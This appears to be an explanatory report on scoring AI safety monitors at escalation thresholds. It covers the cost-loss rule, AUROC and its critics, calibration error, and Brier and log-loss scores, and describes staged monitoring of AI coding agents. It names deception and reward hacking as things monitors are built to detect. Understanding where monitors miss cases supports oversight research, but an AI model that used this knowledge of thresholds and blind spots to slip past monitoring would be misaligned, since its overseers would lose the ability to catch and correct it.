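# Scoring AI safety monitors at the thresholds where people step in

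## How a monitor's score becomes a decision to intervene

A safety monitor is a classifier that checks the work of another AI system. It takes something the system has produced, such as an answer to a user or a command that a coding agent is about to run, and scores how likely it is to be dangerous. Developers rely on monitors because people can read only a small fraction of what AI systems now produce. Cases that score above a threshold are escalated, meaning they are passed to a person or to a stricter step such as blocking, and the rest go through unread. The decision threshold, also called the operating point, is the probability of danger above which a case is escalated.

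In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own by using tools and running commands. When a developer has to choose between two monitors, the usual measures of a classifier's quality can rank them differently. Many of those measures grade the scores as a whole, although a score affects what happens only by falling above or below the threshold for stepping in. If staff escalate at 2%, it makes no practical difference whether a case scores 90% or 95%. People disagree about whether a good measure should therefore ignore such differences, and much of the argument comes from weather forecasting and medicine, where people have acted on probabilities for far longer.

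### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

The simplest monitors score one output at a time. For agents, the obvious unit to score is a single action, and many safety controls work that way, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this breaks down for agents that work for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that scores the trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions, as it unfolds.

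Any error rate a developer quotes depends on whether it is counted per action or per trajectory. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would raise about five false alarms over a trajectory of 500 harmless actions. A comparison of two monitors has to use the same unit for both.

Monitors also differ in their inputs. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring that text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Other monitors use the model's activations instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes to produce each word.

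A flag can lead to many different responses. The cheapest is review by another model, often a slower and more capable one. Human review costs more. The system can also pause the agent and ask its user whether to continue, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor does, or block the action outright. If the flagged item comes from a customer, the company may suspend the account. Each of these responses does some harm when the flag is wrong. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory safeguards deliberately conservative and has since kept tuning them to reduce needless interruptions without weakening the protection.

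### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's chain of thought, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Over tens of millions of trajectories, the system sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity.

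That is fewer than one moderate alert per ten thousand trajectories. This is a modest workload for reviewers, but the count alone is little evidence of the monitor's quality. Judging quality would require knowing how many of the thousand alerts concerned real misbehaviour, and how much misbehaviour there was in the millions of trajectories that nobody looked at. The absence of top-severity alerts is equally consistent with no such event having occurred and with the monitor having missed one.

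OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring system in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system. Activation classifiers run at every token, the word fragment that a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is false. If they cannot,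 OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

A score therefore leads to several decisions in a row, each with its own threshold and its own consequences if the alarm is false. A needless alarm from the activation classifiers uses some computing time, whereas a needless page takes up half an hour for three teams and may halt a training run. The 30-minute rule also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on. That makes sense if a real breach would do far more harm than an unnecessary pause, because then even a modest remaining probability of a breach justifies stopping.

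The phrase "likely violation of a critical security boundary" contains two thresholds. "Critical" sets an outcome threshold, which is how severe the harm must be to count, much as a rule might count rain as heavy above 50 mm. "Likely" sets a decision threshold, which is how probable the violation must be before someone intervenes. A company can change either threshold without changing the other.

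### Hits, misses and false alarms

Weather warnings have the same structure as monitor alerts, with the advantage that the outcome is known afterwards. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, compared two Australian Bureau of Meteorology systems on 78,713 next-day rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. More than 50 mm fell in 524 of those cases, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, was 0.67%.

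One of the systems was the official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand. Warning whenever this forecast put the chance of more than 50 mm of rain above 25% would have produced 877 warnings. Heavy rain followed 346 of them. The detection rate, the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, was 346 out of 524, or 66%. The false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that it flags, was 531 out of 78,189, or 0.68%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, was 346 out of 877, or 39%.

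It can seem odd that a system which wrongly flags fewer than one safe case in a hundred should be wrong in six warnings out of ten. The base rate explains it. Safe cases outnumbered dangerous ones by about 149 to 1, so a tiny share of them was still a larger number than all the hits. The effect grows as danger becomes rarer. With the same detection rate and false-alarm rate but a base rate of one in 10,000, precision would fall to about 1%. (Meteorologists also report a "false alarm ratio", which is the share of warnings that prove wrong, or one minus precision. It was 61% here, and readers who confuse it with the false-alarm rate will be out by a factor of nearly a hundred.)

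The other system, which was automated, was more cautious about issuing warnings. Under the same 25% rule, it produced 433 warnings, of which 228 were right, a precision of 53%. Its detection rate was only 44%, but its false-alarm rate was 0.26%. These figures don't determine which system is better, because the automated one misses more storms but raises fewer false alarms.

They also do not settle where to put the threshold. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster can get a perfect detection rate by always warning and a perfect false alarm ratio by never warning. Setting targets for both measures does not fully solve the problem. The Bureau wants its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of events in a year, with a false alarm ratio of at most 40%. Suppose that late in the year a region is comfortably above the first target but failing the second. The forecaster's best way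 to meet both is then to stop warning unless a fire weather event is nearly certain, which residents would not want.

### The cost-loss rule

What is missing is a statement of how bad each kind of error is. Let C be the cost of escalating a case, and let L be the loss that escalation prevents if the case is dangerous. Suppose the case has probability p of being dangerous. Escalating it costs C for certain. Letting it through costs nothing if it is safe and L if it is dangerous, which comes to pL on average. Escalating is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, or

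p > C/L.

The cost ratio, c, is C/L. If a review costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1,000 whenever the case is dangerous, c is 20/1,000, or 2%, and the rule is to escalate every case with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

At 2%, 50 reviews cost 1,000 and catch one dangerous case that would also have cost 1,000, so the developer breaks even. Above 2%, the reviews save more than they cost. Even so, 2% feels too low to many people, because 49 of every 50 reviews at that level find nothing.

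*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the cost model behind this rule to a 1922 article on weather warnings by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. Meteorologists usually cite later statements of it, by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. In medicine, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer reached the same rule with their treatment threshold. If treating a healthy patient does harm H and treating a sick one brings a net benefit B, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B). Substituting C for H and L − C for B gives the same threshold, C/L.

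One can also use the rule in reverse, to infer the values that a threshold implies. Guidelines for tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, have recommended it at an estimated risk of 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends a threshold of 3%. A threshold of 1.66% implies that the burden of the drug is about a sixtieth of the loss it averts, while 3% implies about a thirty-third. Any company that escalates at a fixed score has made a similar judgement, even if it hasn't written it down.

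The derivation makes three assumptions. First, C must be smaller than L, or escalation would never be worth it, and larger than zero, or staff might as well escalate everything. Second, a review must cost the same for safe and dangerous cases. Flores and colleagues consider this usually true, but warn that where it fails, comparisons across different cost ratios are invalid. Third, the decisions must be independent. They aren't for a team that can review exactly 50 cases a day, because each case it takes on pushes another one out.

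For AI monitors, the assumption most likely to cause trouble is about L, the loss that escalation actually prevents, which may be much less than the damage a dangerous action would do. If reviewers approve half of the dangerous cases they see, reviewing a dangerous case prevents an average loss of 500 instead of 1,000, and the right threshold rises to 4%. Harsher interventions also raise the threshold. If wrongly suspending an account costs 200 and a review costs 20, suspension requires a probability of 20%, so a score of 10% can justify a review but not a suspension.

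### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule requires a probability, but a monitor outputs a score. The score can serve as the probability if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 2% of all cases scored 0.02 turn out to be dangerous. Flores and colleagues prove that the best threshold for a calibrated score is exactly c. Their proof considers what happens when the threshold is raised slightly. This affects only the cases right at the old threshold, which now go through without review. Each safe case avoids the loss from a needless review, and each dangerous case adds the loss from a miss. These effects balance when the dangerous share of the affected cases equals c. Because the score is calibrated, that share equals the score at the threshold, so the best threshold is c.

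If the monitor isn't calibrated, the developer has to find the score at which the observed share of dangerous cases equals c and put the threshold there, which amounts to recalibrating the monitor at one point. The official Australian forecast, for example, overstated the chance of heavy rain and did best with the threshold at a stated 34% instead of the Bureau's nominal 25%. The automated system understated the chance and did best at 16%. Taggart and colleagues scored both systems with extra weight on rain above 100 mm and found that moving the threshold improved the official forecast's score by 7% and the automated system's by 3%.

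The base rate does not appear in the rule p > c, but it affects the decision through calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on a test set in which half the cases are dangerous, then deploys it where only 1 in 100 is dangerous. On the test set, a score of 0.80 meant odds of 4 to 1 that a case was dangerous. If dangerous and safe cases otherwise look the same in deployment as they did in the test, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 4 to 99, and the true probability is about 4%. A developer who trusted the 0.80 and suspended the account would be wrong about 96 times in 100. Test sets for monitors often contain far more dangerous cases than real traffic does, so this error is easy to make.

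### Regret

The cost-loss model also gives a way to grade a monitor after the fact. The total expense is C for every escalation plus L for every miss. Even with perfect foresight, the developer would have paid C for each dangerous case, so subtracting that amount leaves only the cost of errors. A hit then costs nothing, a false alarm costs C, and a miss costs L − C. With the figures above, a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 980, so one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms. The subtraction does not change which monitor scores better, because the amount subtracted depends only on how many cases were dangerous.

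Dividing by L puts everything on a common scale, on which a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The average cost of errors per case on this scale is regret. If π is the base rate, then

regret = c × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × (1 − detection rate).

For the rainfall counts, a threshold of 25% corresponds to c = 0.25, so a false alarm has a weight of 0.25 and a miss 0.75. The official forecast had 531 false alarms and 178 misses, for a weighted total of 266. The automated system had 205 and 296, for a weighted total of 273. Divided by the 78,713 forecasts, these totals are about 0.0034 and 0.0035 per forecast. The two systems behave very differently but are almost equally good for someone who uses these weights, and a gap this small is probably due to chance.

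The automated forecast does better on an unweighted count of errors. It was wrong 501 times and the official forecast 709 times, so it has the higher accuracy, which is the share of all decisions that are correct. Up to a change of scale, accuracy is equivalent to regret with c set to one half, which treats a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that for storms or for dangerous AI actions. When one case in a hundred is dangerous, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Accuracy is still the measure that machine-learning researchers use most. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at two of them more than half of the papers that evaluated a two-way classifier reported accuracy.

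But regret depends on c, and a developer may not know c, or may need one monitor for several uses with different values of c. The remaining measures differ in how they handle this problem, and a small invented example is enough to contrast them.

### Two monitors

A developer has 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous, and two monitors that have scored all of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, each monitor gives only two different scores.

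| Monitor | Score | Outputs with this score | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| A | 0.004 | 9,925 | 40 | 9,885 |
| B | 0.10 | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| B | 0.0011 | 9,100 | 10 | 9,090 |

Apart from rounding, every score in the table equals the share of dangerous outputs among those that received it. Which monitor is better?

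## The case for AUROC and other ranking measures

Monitor B is clearly better by AUROC, with 0.909 to monitor A's 0.799. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that scored outputs at random would get 0.5, and one that ranked every dangerous output above every safe one would get 1. Monitor A scores the dangerous output higher in 59.9% of such pairs and ties in 40.0%, so its AUROC is 0.599 plus half of 0.400. Monitor B scores the dangerous output higher in 82.6% of pairs and ties in 16.5%.

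AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. Flores and colleagues trace the plot to radar research in the early 1950s, after which it spread to experimental psychology, then radiology, then machine learning. The area under the curve equals the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%.

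The curves of A and B cross at a false-alarm rate of about 6%. A detects more below that rate and B detects more above it, so neither monitor is better at every threshold. In *Measuring classifier performance*, David Hand (2009) expects such crossings to be common, because people mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a study of ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

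### Why use only the order of the scores

Many monitor scores are not probabilities. An activation probe may output a raw number with no natural scale, and an 8 on a language model's 1-to-10 suspicion scale is not an 80% probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can compare the probe with the rating without converting either. Flores and colleagues say this helped AUROC spread in machine learning when popular classifiers had wildly miscalibrated scores. Methods for recalibrating scores are now standard, which somewhat weakens this argument for AUROC. But recalibration needs labelled dangerous cases in realistic proportions, and a developer may not have them.

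The team that trains a monitor may also have to decide which version to keep before the threshold is set. At that point it often doesn't know how many reviewers there will be, or whether a flag will lead to a quick check or a suspended account.

Another advantage of AUROC is that it does not change with the base rate. Suppose the developer had tested the two monitors on 100 dangerous and 100 safe outputs, instead of 100 and 9,900. The expected AUROCs would be the same, because each compares one dangerous output with one safe one, however many there are of each. Precision, however, would rise from 80% to 99.7% among A's high-scoring outputs and from 10% to 92% among B's. An AUROC measured on a test set with a disproportionate number of dangerous cases therefore still applies in deployment, but only if the dangerous and safe cases in the test resemble the real ones in everything except their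 proportions.

When dangerous cases are few, AUROC is also steadier than the detection rate at one threshold. In a test set with 20 dangerous cases, the detection rate drops by five percentage points if one of them slips from just above the threshold to just below it. If that slip takes the case below another 1% of the safe cases, AUROC drops by 0.01/20, or 0.0005. This steadiness is useful during development, when the aim is to find out whether a change helped at all. But some of it comes from comparisons that don't affect any decision, such as whether a case that nobody will ever review sits at the 40th or the 60th percentile.

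### Reviewing the top K cases

If a team can review a fixed number of cases a day, K, only the ranking matters. Staff read the K cases with the highest scores, whatever those scores mean as probabilities. The relative costs of false alarms and misses don't matter either. Swapping a safe case in the queue for a dangerous one removes a false alarm, which saves c, and a miss, which saves 1 − c, so the total saving is 1 whatever c is. Flores and colleagues use this to show that, for a fixed K, precision, detection rate and net benefit (a cost-weighted count of hits minus false alarms) all rank monitors in the same order. The developer can compare monitors by counting the dangerous cases in each one's top K.

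Which monitor finds more dangerous outputs can depend on K, the number of outputs the team can review. With 500 reviews, a team using monitor A reads all 75 high-scoring outputs, of which 60 are dangerous. It then reads 425 low-scoring outputs chosen at random and can expect to find about 2 more, for a total of about 62. A team using monitor B reads 500 of its 900 high-scoring outputs and finds about 50. With 1,000 reviews, the team using A finds about 64 and the team using B about 90. The two teams find the same number at about 620 reviews.

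AUROC becomes relevant when K is unknown or keeps changing, and the developer wants a monitor that does well over the whole range.

### Hand's objection

Staff often escalate cases without a quota. Under the cost-loss rule, they escalate every case whose probability of danger exceeds c, regardless of how other cases score. Hand argues that AUROC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a guide to such decisions.

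His argument begins with a developer who does not know c. A reasonable course is to work out the regret at each plausible cost ratio and take an average, giving more weight to the likelier ratios. Hand proved that AUROC is an average of this type. For a calibrated monitor and a base rate of π,

AUROC = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the average takes each case's score in turn as the cost ratio. The weights therefore come from the monitor's own scores.

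This weighting is odd for the two invented monitors. Monitor A scores 99.25% of outputs at 0.004, so its AUROC puts 99.25% of the weight on a cost ratio of 0.4%, where a miss is about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. The other 0.75% falls on a ratio of 80%, where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Monitor B's AUROC puts 91% of its weight on a ratio of 0.11%, where a miss is about 900 times as bad as a false alarm, and 9% on a ratio of 10%, where a miss is nine times as bad. Neither AUROC gives any weight to 2%, the cost ratio in the earlier review example.

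How bad it is to miss a dangerous action, compared with interrupting a harmless one, depends on the deployment, not on which monitor the developer uses. Hand likens letting this weighting vary between monitors to comparing two people's heights after measuring one in inches and the other in centimetres.

His remedy, the H measure, averages regret using the same weights for every classifier. On a small set of bank-customer data, he compared a model built on personal details, such as age and number of children, with one built on housing and loan costs. The housing and loan model scored higher on AUROC (0.591 to 0.567), but the personal-details model scored higher on the H measure (0.038 to 0.035). Both models were poor and the gaps were small, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank models differently.

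Someone still has to choose the weights. Hand's default treated the two kinds of error symmetrically, which users with rare classes, including one with a base rate of 0.032%, found unsuitable. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) therefore proposed a default whose weight peaks where the cost ratio equals the base rate. The peak is very flat. At a base rate of 1%, the average cost ratio under these weights is about 34%, and only about a tenth of the weight lies below 5%. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers choose their own weights for each problem and report the default alongside.

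### The reply

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that people will use the best possible threshold for whatever cost ratio they face. They find this far too optimistic, since users may not know how to find that threshold, and the threshold that works best on test data may not work best in use.

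They suppose instead that someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold. This amounts to flagging a randomly chosen share of cases, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. They also treat all cost ratios as equally likely, independently of the threshold. Under these assumptions, expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the incoherence disappears because the weights are the same for every monitor.

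In later work, the same researchers used costs to set the share of cases flagged. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) compared two standard classifiers, a naive Bayes model and a decision tree, on the same test data. The naive Bayes model ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67, but its scores were poor estimates of probability. When the researchers treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold from the cost ratio, the tree had the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328. When they used the cost ratio to set the share of cases flagged, the naive Bayes model had a loss of 0.188, the lowest of any combination they tried, against 0.248 for the tree. A developer who cannot recalibrate a badly calibrated monitor may still get a low loss this way if the monitor ranks cases well.

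However, the two classes in that example were about equally common. When danger is rare, neither way of choosing the share makes much sense. The random rule flags half of all cases on average, so at a base rate of 1% even a monitor with a perfect ranking would be wrong about 49% of the time. The cost-driven rule flags a share equal to the weight on a miss, 1 − c. If c is 2%, it flags 98% of all cases, whether one in two is dangerous or one in 10,000.

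### Which assumption fits a review queue

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) concede that AUROC is coherent if limited resources mean that staff will investigate a fixed but unknown share of cases. They still consider it inappropriate, because using it amounts to assuming that staff are as likely to examine almost every case as hardly any.

Staffing determines how many cases people read from a review queue, so it is sensible to compare monitors at equal shares flagged, even though the same share implies a different probability threshold for each monitor. But AUROC, read as an average over shares flagged, weights every share equally, and no developer is as likely to review 90% of its traffic as 1%. In OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, fewer than one trajectory in ten thousand led to a moderate-severity alert. Shares that small together get only a ten-thousandth of AUROC's total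 weight.

By Hand's formula, when every share of outputs reviewed is equally likely, the average detection rate is half the base rate plus AUROC times the share of cases that are safe. Monitor A then finds about 80 of the 100 dangerous outputs on average, and monitor B just over 90. If the team instead expects to review between 0 and 1,000 outputs, with each number equally likely, A finds about 59 on average and B about 50. B's higher AUROC comes entirely from workloads above 620 reviews, and mostly from workloads in the thousands.

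A team need not fill its review quota. Flores and colleagues note that top-K measures make sense only if more than K cases would benefit from being flagged. With c at 2%, monitor A's 75 high-scoring outputs are worth reviewing and the rest, at a probability of 0.4%, are not, so a team with room for 500 should stop at 75. Its decisions then depend on each output's probability and not on the team's capacity, so Hand's objection applies again. With monitor B, the same team would have 900 outputs worth reviewing and could review only 500 of them. Automatic blocking usually has no review queue, so Hand's objection applies there too.

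### Partial AUROC

An obvious fix is to measure the area under only the useful part of the curve. Partial AUROC typically covers false-alarm rates from zero to some limit, and dividing it by the width of that range gives the average detection rate within it. With a limit of 1%, monitor A averages 56% and monitor B under 6%. This fixes the main problem with uniform weighting, because results at false-alarm rates that no team could tolerate no longer count.

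Whether A or B scores higher now depends on the limit. A still leads by 61% to 53% when the limit is 10%, but B leads by 72% to 64% when it is 20%. The order changes at about 13%, and the measure gives developers no basis for choosing a limit. Flores and colleagues also question weighting false-alarm rates evenly within the range.

Someone who applies the same false-alarm limit to two monitors can still be acting on two different views of how bad a miss is. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the next case in line has a 0.4% chance of being dangerous under monitor A and a 10% chance under monitor B. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that partial AUROC can be coherent or incoherent, depending on how one chooses the range and the threshold within it.

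Flores and colleagues tried bounding the range by score instead. For a calibrated monitor, their version averages regret over the cases whose scores fall between two chosen probabilities. The monitor's own scores still determine the weights, and if no scores fall in the range, there is nothing to average. Neither A nor B has any scores between 1% and 5%, for example. Flores and colleagues advise against using the measure.

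### What researchers report

Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that by 2013 more than 6,000 papers a year were using AUROC. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from 2024 and found that the use of AUROC varies by field. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% of the papers with binary classifiers reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Accuracy was the most common measure at the other two conferences surveyed, with 55.8% at ICML, which covers machine learning in general, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. Measures that score the predicted probabilities, such as the Brier score, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

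Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, read the papers. The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet rechecked the ones Haiku had picked out and confirmed the pattern. The researchers checked only a handful by hand, and found the labels for accuracy and AUROC good but those for precision and detection rate sometimes debatable. The large gaps between fields are probably real, but the figures are unlikely to be accurate to the decimal place.

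Flores and colleagues pick a measure for each setting based on whether the decisions are independent and whether the developer knows the threshold when choosing a model.

| | Each case decided on its own | Fixed number of cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision or detection rate in the top K |

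Log loss is another penalty on stated probabilities. The precision-recall curve plots precision against detection rate. The table includes accuracy as the special case of net benefit where c is one half. AUROC is appropriate only when there is a quota whose size is uncertain.

Flores and colleagues believe that most real deployments belong in the top-left cell, where each case stands alone and the threshold is uncertain. Sonnet's reading of the surveyed papers supported this view, but they left that result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning than spotting the name of a measure. A monitor can belong in several cells at once if the same score both fills a review queue and triggers an automatic block. A good ranking is not enough for the block, because the developer also has to know what a score of 0.10 means.

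## The case for average calibration and scores over all thresholds

Monitor B gives 900 outputs a score of 0.10, and 90 of those outputs are dangerous. Because the score matches the fraction that are dangerous, teams with very different plans can all use it. A team that reviews everything above 2% should read all 900 outputs, and a team that suspends accounts above 20% should suspend no accounts over them. Neither team has to retrain the monitor, and its developer doesn't need to know about either team.

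The best conceivable monitor would state the exact probability of danger given everything in its input. The main argument for judging monitors by their calibration is that people can act on any calibrated score as if it came from that ideal monitor, however bad each kind of mistake would be for them (*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, 2025). *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that a predictor is calibrated if and only if nobody, facing any decision, could reduce their losses by systematically reinterpreting its scores, such as by treating every 10% as 30%.

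Thresholds also change, for instance when a company finds that its reviewers miss more than it had assumed. If the score is calibrated, the company then only has to change the threshold. Even people who face the same decision may need different thresholds. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives the example of aggressive cancer surgery, which might be worthwhile above a 10% risk of progression for a young patient and above 20% for an old one, because the young patient stands to gain more. A young patient and an old one who both have a 15% risk should then get different advice. Grading the risk model at a single threshold assumes that all patients share that threshold.

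### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the cases into groups by score, often ten groups of equal width, and finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of cases that are dangerous. ECE is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all cases in the group) × |share dangerous − average score|.

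An ECE of 0.05 means the scores are off by five percentage points on average. Many language models answer "safe" or "unsafe" with a stated confidence, and researchers usually compare that confidence with the share of answers that are right, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) does.

Monitors A and B both have an ECE of zero, apart from rounding. So does a third monitor that gives every output a score of 1%, since 100 of the 10,000 outputs are dangerous. Forecasters call this a climatological forecast. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that a perfectly calibrated score can be useless. Staff who relied on the third monitor could only review every output or none.

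Real moderators show a milder version of the problem. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but it let through 54% of the harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, at 0.168, and let through 7.5%, though it also flagged 27% of the harmless items, compared with 10% for OLMo.

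Hu then recalibrated the models by temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every score by the same constant. This cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions, because the models flagged anything above the default threshold of 50%, and dividing the log odds never moves a score across that line. It can move scores across other thresholds. With OLMo's constant of 2.7, a score of 1% becomes about 15%, so a team that reviews everything above 2% would see a very different queue.

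Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities instead of text, as a detector of deception, reward hacking and other alignment failures. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168. Perfectly calibrated scores would have produced about 0.074 by chance on samples that small. Jev ranked cases well, but its average score typically missed a benchmark's base rate by 12.5 percentage points. The pooled figure can therefore understate the error that someone would see when using the model in one setting.

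### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a dangerous output and 0 for a safe one. Monitor A gives a score of 0.80 to 60 dangerous outputs, which add 0.2² = 0.04 each, and to 15 safe ones, which add 0.8² = 0.64 each, for a subtotal of 12. The 40 dangerous outputs that it scores at 0.004 add almost 1 each, and the other safe outputs add almost nothing. The sum over all outputs is about 52, which makes the Brier score about 0.0052.

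Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to what happened. A dangerous output scored at 0.80 adds 0.22, and one scored at 0.004 adds 5.5. Log loss has no upper limit, unlike squared error, which cannot exceed 1. A monitor that scores a dangerous output at exactly zero has an infinite log loss.

| Monitor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
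| A | 0.799 | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.909 | 0 | 0.0091 | 0.037 |
| Always 1% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

Lower is better for the last three columns. The Brier score and log loss both rank A ahead of B and the useless monitor last, whereas AUROC ranks B ahead of A.

A leads because it separates the outputs more sharply. A calibrated monitor's Brier score equals π(1 − π), here 0.0099, minus its resolution, which measures how widely the share of dangerous cases in each score group varies around the base rate. A's resolution is 0.0047 and B's is 0.0008. Miscalibration adds the average squared gap between score and frequency. Because the Brier score measures poor separation and poor calibration in the same units, a developer can see whether an improvement in one is worth a loss in the other. Flores and colleagues point out that the common practice of reporting AUROC and ECE side by side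 doesn't allow this comparison.

Both scores are also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating its true belief. If a case has a 2% chance of being dangerous, scoring it at q instead raises the expected Brier score by (q − 0.02)². ECE isn't strictly proper, so a supplier could replace all of A's scores with 1% and keep an ECE of zero, even though the Brier score would nearly double. Zhu and colleagues warn that under a measure that isn't strictly proper, a wrong model can match or beat the true one even with unlimited test data.

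### Why a proper score is an average over thresholds

Squared error adds up the losses from decisions at every possible threshold, although its connection to decisions isn't obvious.

Consider a safe output that a monitor scores at 0.80. Everyone whose cost ratio c is below 0.80 escalates it and pays c for the false alarm. Everyone else lets it through and pays nothing. If all cost ratios from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average cost is the integral of c from 0 to 0.80, which is 0.32. The squared error is 0.64, exactly twice that. For a dangerous output with score s, everyone whose cost ratio is above s misses it and pays 1 − c, and the average cost is (1 − s)²/2, again half the squared error. Averaging over all the outputs gives

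Brier score = 2 × (regret averaged evenly over cost ratios from 0 to 1),

provided that all users set their threshold equal to their cost ratio. Monitor A's average regret is 0.0026 and its Brier score is 0.0052.

The factor of 2 between the Brier score and the average regret is easy to omit. Flores and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at c and the cost of a miss at 1 − c, as this report does, but state that the Brier score equals the average regret. Zhu and colleagues correctly state that the average regret is half the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues double both costs, which makes the two quantities equal. The factor cannot change which monitor is better, but omitting it when converting a Brier score into money would give twice the true cost.

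The same calculation gives log loss if each cost ratio c is weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). For a safe output, the false-alarm cost c times this weight is 1/(1 − c), and integrating over c from 0 to s gives −ln(1 − s). For a dangerous output, the result is −ln s. The weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 50% and about 51 at 2%, so log loss depends much more on decisions where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

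Any other set of weights w(c), as long as none is negative, also gives a proper score:

score = ∫ w(c) × regret(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1.

Conversely, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome has this form, apart from some technical exceptions. Shuford and colleagues published the first version of this result in 1966, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Schervish with the general version in 1989. Flores and colleagues credit Schervish with recognizing that the integral runs over simple two-way decisions with different cost ratios. Savage had described the same family of scores using convex functions in 1971, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the convex function t² gives the Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a similar result for the Brier score in the work of the meteorologist Allan Murphy, whose cost-loss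 model differs from theirs only by constants.

The formula also shows why honest reporting gets the best expected score. Suppose the true probability is 2% and the monitor reports 6%. People with thresholds below 2% or above 6% act as they would have with the true figure. Those in between escalate a case they should have let through, and someone with threshold c loses c − 0.02 on average. If every threshold has some weight, every misstatement therefore worsens the expected score. If a range of thresholds has no weight, a supplier can misstate probabilities within that range without penalty, and the score is proper but not strictly proper. A customer whose threshold later moved into that range would then rely on probabilities that nobody had checked. This is a good reason to cover all thresholds when a monitor is sold to many companies or a public benchmark has unknown users.

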